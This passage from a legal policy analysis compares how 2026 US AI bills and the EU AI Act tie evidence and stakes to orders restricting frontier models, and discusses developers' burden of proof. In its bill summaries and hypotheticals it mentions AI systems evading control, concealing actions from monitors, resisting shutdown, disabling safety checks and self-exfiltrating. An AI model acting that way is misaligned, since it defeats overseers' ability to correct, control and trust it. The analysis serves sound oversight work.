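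An opponent of severe measures can therefore reply that poor evidence justifies disclosure duties but not a suspension. This is mostly right. If companies conceal bad news, officials should suspect that the danger is greater than it appears, but they can't tell from the concealment how much greater. A disclosure duty is a small burden, deals with the concealment directly and is useful even if the danger turns out to be small. Casper and colleagues mainly object to postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence, and that objection gives little support to the two upper rungs.

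Disclosure also takes time, and it is of little use if officials have no legal power to act on what they learn. A company cannot disclose a measurement it never took. The reply is weakest when a developer refuses to disclose, because the developer has then chosen to leave officials with poor evidence. If officials could respond only by imposing more disclosure duties, the developer could stay under the lightest restrictions by remaining silent.

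### Putting the burden on the company that holds the data

A legislature could respond to that problem by placing a burden of proof on the developer. Lawyers distinguish two such burdens. A party with the burden of production has to produce evidence, and a party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence leaves the judge undecided. A law can put the burden of production on the developer while leaving the burden of persuasion on the government.

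The best argument for shifting either burden is that the developer can meet it far more easily. Officials would need months to reconstruct how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while Anthropic already has the figures. American law puts the burden on drug companies, which may not sell a new drug until they have shown that it is safe and effective. In the Benzene case the Supreme Court left the burden with the agency, but the justices were interpreting one statute, and Congress could write an AI law differently.

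If a developer had to persuade officials that its research was safe, it could offer inadequate evidence, as Anthropic's own record shows. In February 2026 the company reported a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

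According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that only Anthropic could supply, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. A strict burden of persuasion would have required a regulator with only this report to restrict a model that METR considered safe, whereas a burden of production would have let the regulator send the report back and demand a better survey and the underlying data.

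If a developer refuses to produce its data, officials could treat the refusal as evidence of acceleration. Courts sometimes draw a similar inference when someone destroys or withholds a document. The strength of this evidence depends on why companies refuse. Suppose 30% of developers have doubled their pace, 80% of those withhold their figures, and 10% of the others do. A developer that withholds its figures then has a 77% chance of having doubled its pace. If half of the others also withhold theirs, to protect trade secrets, the chance falls to 41%.

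Officials could learn more from a company's silence if they removed its legitimate reason for withholding evidence. Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is a reasonable objection to publishing the evidence but a weak one to showing it to officials who must keep it secret. METR's staff saw much of it on roughly those terms. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the information. A standing duty on companies to report confidentially to a regulator would be fairer than a subpoena to a single company, especially one that let evaluators in voluntarily. But the regulator would then hold secrets worth billions of dollars, and a leak could speed up the research it was worried about.

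The law should also ask developers only for proof that their records can provide. Nobody can prove that research will never lead to a catastrophe, so a developer with that burden would always lose, however safe it was. A better rule would apply once an agreed index showed that a company's progress had sped up by a set amount. The law could then presume that AI was responsible unless the company showed that computing power, hiring or something else explained the change. METR could rule out faster growth in training compute from records that Anthropic already kept. A developer without such records could not rebut the presumption, so it would have a reason to start measuring.

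Even complete disclosure would leave some cases undecided. METR and Anthropic's own researchers saw the redacted evidence and were still unsure how to interpret much of it. The law would have to specify whether unclear evidence counts against the developer, and the answer could depend on how severe the restriction is. Counting it against the developer could be reasonable if the result were only an audit, since a mistaken audit would do little harm to a developer that posed no danger. A suspension could make the same developer lose a year's work over data that nobody, including its own staff, could interpret.

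## How laws and bills of 2026 combine proof and stakes

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the bills that would let the federal government stop a frontier AI model. The bills set out how much danger, and how much proof of it, officials would need before acting. One House bill would let them act before anything had gone wrong if they found that a large harm was imminent, while another would require them to wait for an incident. The European Union's AI Act is already in force, and EU officials have been able to use their powers over the most capable models since August.

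### Orders for an imminent danger

The broadest bill in the U.S. House of Representatives is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An order could cover all work on the model or only part of it, such as one group of users or one purpose. A deployment restriction and a training suspension, the two highest rungs of the ladder, would therefore depend on the same legal test.

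The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model does at least one of three things. The first is helping someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that public sources could not. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

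The possible harm has to pass a fixed minimum, but the definition ignores how far it exceeds that minimum, so a danger that might kill 51 people faces the same test as one that might kill everybody. The minimum is also low compared with what a severe order would cost. On the invented ladder, suspending training costs $45 billion more than restricting deployment, so a suspension to prevent a $1 billion harm would cost far more than the harm itself, even if the harm were certain. A narrow order, such as one barring a model from hacking tasks, would cost far less. The bill does not require the Secretary to compare the cost of an order with the harm it would prevent.

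The FRONTIER Act attaches no percentage or familiar standard of proof to "foreseeable and material". The word "material" might make the size of the harm relevant. In Basic v. Levinson, a 1988 case about company disclosures, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If judges read the bill the same way, a 2% chance of human extinction could be material while a 2% chance of $1 billion in damage might not be. This reading is speculative because the bill doesn't define "material".

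"Imminent" is also loosely defined. The bill says an imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, the risk has to be present but the harm can be years away, so a model that might help somebody build a weapon in 2031 poses an imminent risk today. Judges would probably require more, because the literal reading makes almost every catastrophic risk imminent and the word redundant. They might ask for signs that the harm itself was close, as American courts do when a state punishes someone for urging a crowd to break the law.

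The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would require only a "preliminary determination" of imminent risk and no technical assessment. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing that there was no time. The order would lapse after at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not then issue another against substantially the same activity unless the facts were materially different.

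To keep a restriction in place, the Secretary would have to make a written finding that states its factual basis and issue a final order before the provisional order expired. The final order would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

Suppose the Commerce Department serves a provisional order on 1 March, and the developer asks for a hearing on 11 March, the last day allowed. The Secretary must decide by 10 April, and the provisional order ends by 15 April. If the Secretary issues a final order on 14 April, it lasts until 13 July. The developer could therefore be restricted for almost four and a half months before the department had to make its case again.

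At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define this phrase either, but federal purchasing rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. Under those rules, an agency can temporarily suspend a contractor on adequate evidence but needs a preponderance of the evidence to bar the contractor for longer. A federal appeals court has compared adequate evidence to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. If the phrase has the same meaning in the FRONTIER Act, officials could halt a company's research on about that much proof.

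Contractors get stronger protection against long exclusions than against short ones, but the bill sets no higher standard of proof for a final order against a developer, or for a fourth renewal, than for the first 45 days. The Secretary would have to give fuller reasons but would not need stronger evidence. The hearing is also a weak check, since the Secretary who issued the order decides the outcome.

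Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A federal court in Washington could then set aside the final order if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges who apply this test mostly ask whether officials looked at the relevant evidence and explained their decision. They don't decide for themselves how dangerous the model is. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the wording appears to prevent any court from considering whether there had been enough evidence for the order.

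The Secretary would not have to try a milder measure first, and could issue an order even if the developer had an easy fix. However, the Secretary would have to lift any part of an order that was no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to do so. This duty to lift is close to the necessity step of the proportionality test, except that it applies after the restriction has begun.

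Secrecy would be harder than it was in 2026. Congress would receive each order within three days, and the department would publish final orders with sensitive passages removed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model by citing imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could avoid all these rules by citing a different reason. For example, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as an unreliable supplier, so this section would probably not have applied.

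### A benefit test for outside assessors

The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions follow the stakes rule more closely. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each. An assessment could begin without evidence of danger. The assessor would report at least every six months and would also examine models the company uses only internally.

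A model could fail this test and still not qualify for an emergency order. Suppose its anticipated benefits are worth $50 billion, and it has a 1% chance of contributing to a $10 trillion catastrophe some years from now. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the assessor should find the safeguards inadequate, but the Secretary might be unable to call the danger imminent. If another model is likely to contribute to a $2 billion cyberattack next week but its benefits far exceed the expected harm, it passes the assessor's test, yet the Secretary could suspend it immediately.

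The assessor's test is also cruder than the stakes rule used for the ladder, which compares the cost of each additional precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a model has $100 billion of benefits and $90 billion of expected harm. A $1 billion safeguard that removed $50 billion of the harm would be worth having, but the model passes without it because its benefits already outweigh its risk. Companies could also make a dangerous model pass by predicting enormous benefits, which are as hard to disprove as enormous harms. For example, a 1% chance of a medical breakthrough worth $50 trillion adds $500 billion to the benefits.

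An assessor who found a failure would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to say how it would respond. The bill would set fines of up to $1 million a day for obstructing the assessor or misreporting, but none for failing the benefit test. Commerce might be able to require corrections through its regulations. If a failure posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the stricter test for emergency orders would then apply.

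Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the new version would still let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards and would not override stronger state laws. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said that clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. If states keep their powers, they could ask developers for information on weaker evidence than the federal government requires.

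### Waiting for an incident

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after the department determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, so a forecast would not be enough, however good it was or however large the harm.

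The incident could be minor. One kind is unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of economic damage. The other kinds, which require no harm, are interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealment of a capability or action from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An AI agent that switched off a safety check to finish a task faster would probably qualify.

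The bill is therefore strict about what officials must prove but lenient about how serious the harm must be. The department would have to prove that an incident had happened, which investigators and courts are good at, and its order would have to be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy". Officials could cut off one user, stop the system from running or shut it down entirely. The listed actions don't mention training, but the list is not exhaustive, so the department might argue that a pause in training was proportionate.

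A covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which people deliberately provoke a model to find its faults. The exclusion is sensible because punishing companies for what they find in tests would discourage testing. But the incidents that alarmed Congress in 2026 began in tests. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A company could argue that a model that breaks out of a test and attacks someone else's computers is still being tested. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as work in a controlled environment, which the model has left.

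When the department writes its rules, the bill also requires it to consider making companies prepare graduated responses, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. These would apply when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, and would depend on how severe and immediate the risk was. This combines a low evidentiary threshold with attention to stakes. But this provision concerns companies' preparations, and the department itself can still issue orders only after an incident.

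Companies would have fewer protections than under the FRONTIER Act. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Orders would have no end date, and disobeying one could cost $20 million a day. An open-ended order may be reasonable at first for a shutdown after a real incident, but it becomes harder to defend as the months pass, because nobody has to show that the danger continues.

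### Europe's stages

Articles 90 to 93 of the EU's AI Act give the European Commission a series of powers over general-purpose AI models. First, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The wording is close to the "reasonable suspicion" that American police must have before stopping someone.

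The Commission can also request documents and any other information it needs to check whether a company is obeying the law, even without an alert or any suspicion of wrongdoing. If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable models, could spread widely, and would significantly affect the EU, for instance through reasonably foreseeable harm to public health or safety.

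Article 93 covers the harsher measures. The Commission can require a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". "Serious" presumably refers to how bad the harm would be, or how worried officials are. "Substantiated" requires a minimum weight of evidence, as in the Pfizer case on animal feed. The phrase sets no minimum probability, so a well-supported 2% chance of a vast harm might meet it, but a poorly supported claim that such a harm is likely would not.

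The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Oddly, the article requires a "serious and substantiated concern" only for the milder step of reducing a risk. Restriction and withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a milder measure, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law, but the article itself doesn't require this.

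The following table sets out the powers in the July versions of the two House bills and in the EU law.

| Power | Required stakes | Required evidence | How long it lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: outside assessment | None to begin; the assessor weighs benefits against catastrophic risk | None for routine assessments; officials can order extra ones to monitor significant changes in risk | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months | Commerce can inspect the unredacted report |
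| FRONTIER Act: provisional order | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from listed causes | Preliminary determination of imminent risk; "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing | Up to 45 days | Hearing before the Secretary; no court until a final order |
| FRONTIER Act: final order | The same | Written finding with its factual basis | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Federal court, for arbitrariness |
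| Kill Switch Act: subpoena | None stated | None stated | Not applicable | None stated |
| Kill Switch Act: emergency order | A covered incident, which need not have hurt anyone | Determination that the incident has occurred | No end date | Department, then federal appeals court |
| EU: information request | None | None, if the information is needed to check compliance | Deadline set in the request | EU courts, at the latest when the Commission imposes a fine |
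| EU: evaluation | Systemic risk, or doubt about compliance | Insufficient answers, or a decision to investigate systemic risk | Not stated | The same |
| EU: measures to reduce risk | Systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation | Not stated | The same |
| EU: restriction or withdrawal | None stated separately | "Necessary and appropriate" | Not stated | The same |

All of these texts require almost no evidence for the mildest restrictions, as supporters of matching restrictions to evidence and supporters of matching them to possible harm would both want. The texts differ most over intermediate restrictions. The EU makes officials evaluate a model before they can demand safeguards, while the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary go straight to a suspension.

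### The autumn proposals and a Montana law

Later proposals in Congress move further towards acting before harm occurs. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, one Republican and two Democrats, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That phrase describes how bad the danger is and how soon it could come, but doesn't specify how sure officials must be.

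Transformer reports that the outline would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, the company's models would improve in that time about as much as they used to in three years.

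Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Transformer, the bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Missing evidence would count against the company, as it does with new drugs. The bill's strictness would depend on what the company has to show. Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. Such monitors could supply much of the evidence.

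Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had earlier considered combining a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. A general duty of care would let courts apply Learned Hand's formula to AI companies, mostly after something had gone wrong.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 takes the opposite approach, limiting what officials can do to people who own or use computers for lawful purposes. Any restriction must be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Officials could easily argue that the possible harm is large enough, since stopping a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest, but they would have more trouble demonstrating that the restriction was necessary. The law doesn't relax that requirement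 when the danger is vast but the evidence is weak. It binds only Montana's state and local governments, so a federal suspension order would still apply to a data centre there.

### Proof of acceleration and nothing else

Suppose a very large developer's records show that its models are improving twice as fast as before. Independent evaluators are 90% sure of this, and they have ruled out computing power and hiring as the main causes, which leaves AI as the explanation. The company sells its older models and uses its newest one only for research. Nothing has gone wrong, and nobody can describe how the acceleration would lead to a particular disaster. No court or agency has applied any of these texts to such a case, so the analysis below is inferred from their wording.

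Officials could ask questions under all three texts in the table, though less easily than they might expect. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would send Commerce a quarterly summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI. A company that did not think faster research could lead to a listed disaster might leave the acceleration out. The bill gives Commerce no general subpoena power, but officials could request the material behind an assessor's report. The Kill Switch Act does provide for subpoenas, but the company could object that the speed of its research has nothing to do with shutdowns or incidents, and it might win.

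The Commission is better placed, because the EU law requires developers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks that come from developing them. The law's preamble also mentions models that train other models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed filling the gap in American law by requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Such a duty would cover the evidence of acceleration without anyone having to call acceleration a catastrophic risk.

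An outside audit would probably be possible too. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce can order an extra assessment to monitor "significant changes in risk", and a doubling of pace is a good reason to look for such a change. But the bill covers only risks that arise in the listed ways. With no route to harm, the assessor would have nothing to weigh against the easily described benefits of faster research, and the company would pass. In Europe, the scientists could not easily send an alert, because they would have no concrete, identifiable risk to report, but the AI Office could open an evaluation without an alert.

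The European power may not cover the model that matters most, one used only in the developer's laboratory. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the developer could argue that this exempts the laboratory model. Officials could reply that the developer's duties on its released models cover risks from developing them. That argument would be strongest if the released models had helped to build the unreleased one.

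Officials probably could not lawfully restrict or suspend the work under the FRONTIER Act. Their best argument would be that a company whose AI does most of its research has less control over what it builds, so a model evading control is foreseeable. But an order must describe "with reasonable particularity" the circumstances from which the risk arises, which sets a minimum standard of evidence. Officials who could prove only that research was faster would have no particular circumstances to describe, however large the possible harm.

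The bill does not openly allow a provisional order on weaker evidence, but a determined Secretary might issue one anyway. For the first 45 days, only people who work for the Secretary decide whether the evidence is good enough, and a court could intervene only on constitutional grounds. The bill therefore comes close to creating a short exception to its minimum standard of evidence. It prevents the obvious abuse by banning repeated provisional orders without new facts, but 45 days is still a long time to stop a frontier company without a judge reviewing the evidence.

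Under the Kill Switch Act, officials could not order anything because there has been no incident. The Commission could require the company to reduce risks only if its evaluation found a serious and substantiated concern, and withdrawing a product from sale would not stop the research. Under the MONITOR Act, officials might refuse to approve the company's next release. A refusal could reduce research funding but would not directly slow the research unless approval also covered internal use.

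Only the SAFE AI outline has a power that clearly fits the case. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow could be based on the acceleration itself, so officials would have to prove how fast capabilities were growing, but not how that growth could lead to disaster. They could have strong evidence of the pace, but that evidence would not settle whether the limit was worth imposing. Legislators would have to decide that in advance, when they chose the permitted pace.

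Small changes to the facts would change these answers greatly. If one of the company's research agents hid a failed experiment from a monitor, the Kill Switch Act would treat the concealment as a covered incident. Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, even though that would be only slight evidence of where the acceleration was leading. If investigators instead found that the new model was trying to copy itself to outside computers, the Secretary of Commerce would have a specific danger to describe and could probably suspend work on the model.

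An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs or weights. This would stop a company from escaping the order by passing the model's abilities to a successor. The order would be less effective against automated research. If the suspended model had designed a successor's code and experiments, but the successor had learned from other data, the order would probably not cover the successor unless the Secretary named it too.

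Faster research could also take models out of the bill's reach. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If AI researchers found algorithms that needed a tenth of the computing power, a company could use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶. The new model would not count as a frontier model, so officials could not use their emergency powers on it, even if the faster research was what worried them.

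### Objections from both sides

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes objections both that the draft did too little about danger and that its auditing was too aggressive. People who wanted stronger regulation also disliked its three-year bar on state laws. LawAI, a legal research institute, wanted that bar narrowed and federal powers strengthened. The revised bill addresses part of this complaint by not overriding stronger state laws.

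A common criticism of the July version is that officials would learn much more than they could act on. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* says "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events", and points out that most of the incidents companies must report need not involve harm. This is accurate, but it is partly a defence of the bill. Reporting burdens a company much less than a suspension does, so a law should collect information about many events that would not justify an order. The criticism is stronger for cases that call for more than a report but less than a suspension. An assessor can find that a model's risks outweigh its benefits, but unless the danger is imminent, the bill gives officials little power to make the company fix the problem.

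People who fear that governments will abuse emergency powers, as Winter and Bullock do, have reason to worry about the FRONTIER Act's orders, because one political appointee would bring the charge, hold the hearing and decide whether to renew the order. Expiry dates, publication and reports to Congress reduce the danger. An independent hearing officer with power to end a provisional order would reduce it more, and would hardly hinder the government in a real emergency, because the order would stay in force until the officer decided.

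Both sides also need officials who can tell a real danger from a false alarm. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for this weakness, and the bill's text supports the criticism. The new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would license assessors and read companies' confidential reports, appears only in one line of the definitions, and the only dedicated funding is a fee to cover the cost of registering developers. METR's team needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to judge how fast one company was moving. A Secretary with 45 days and an understaffed office would have to rely heavily on the company's own account, or act without knowing much more than the public does.
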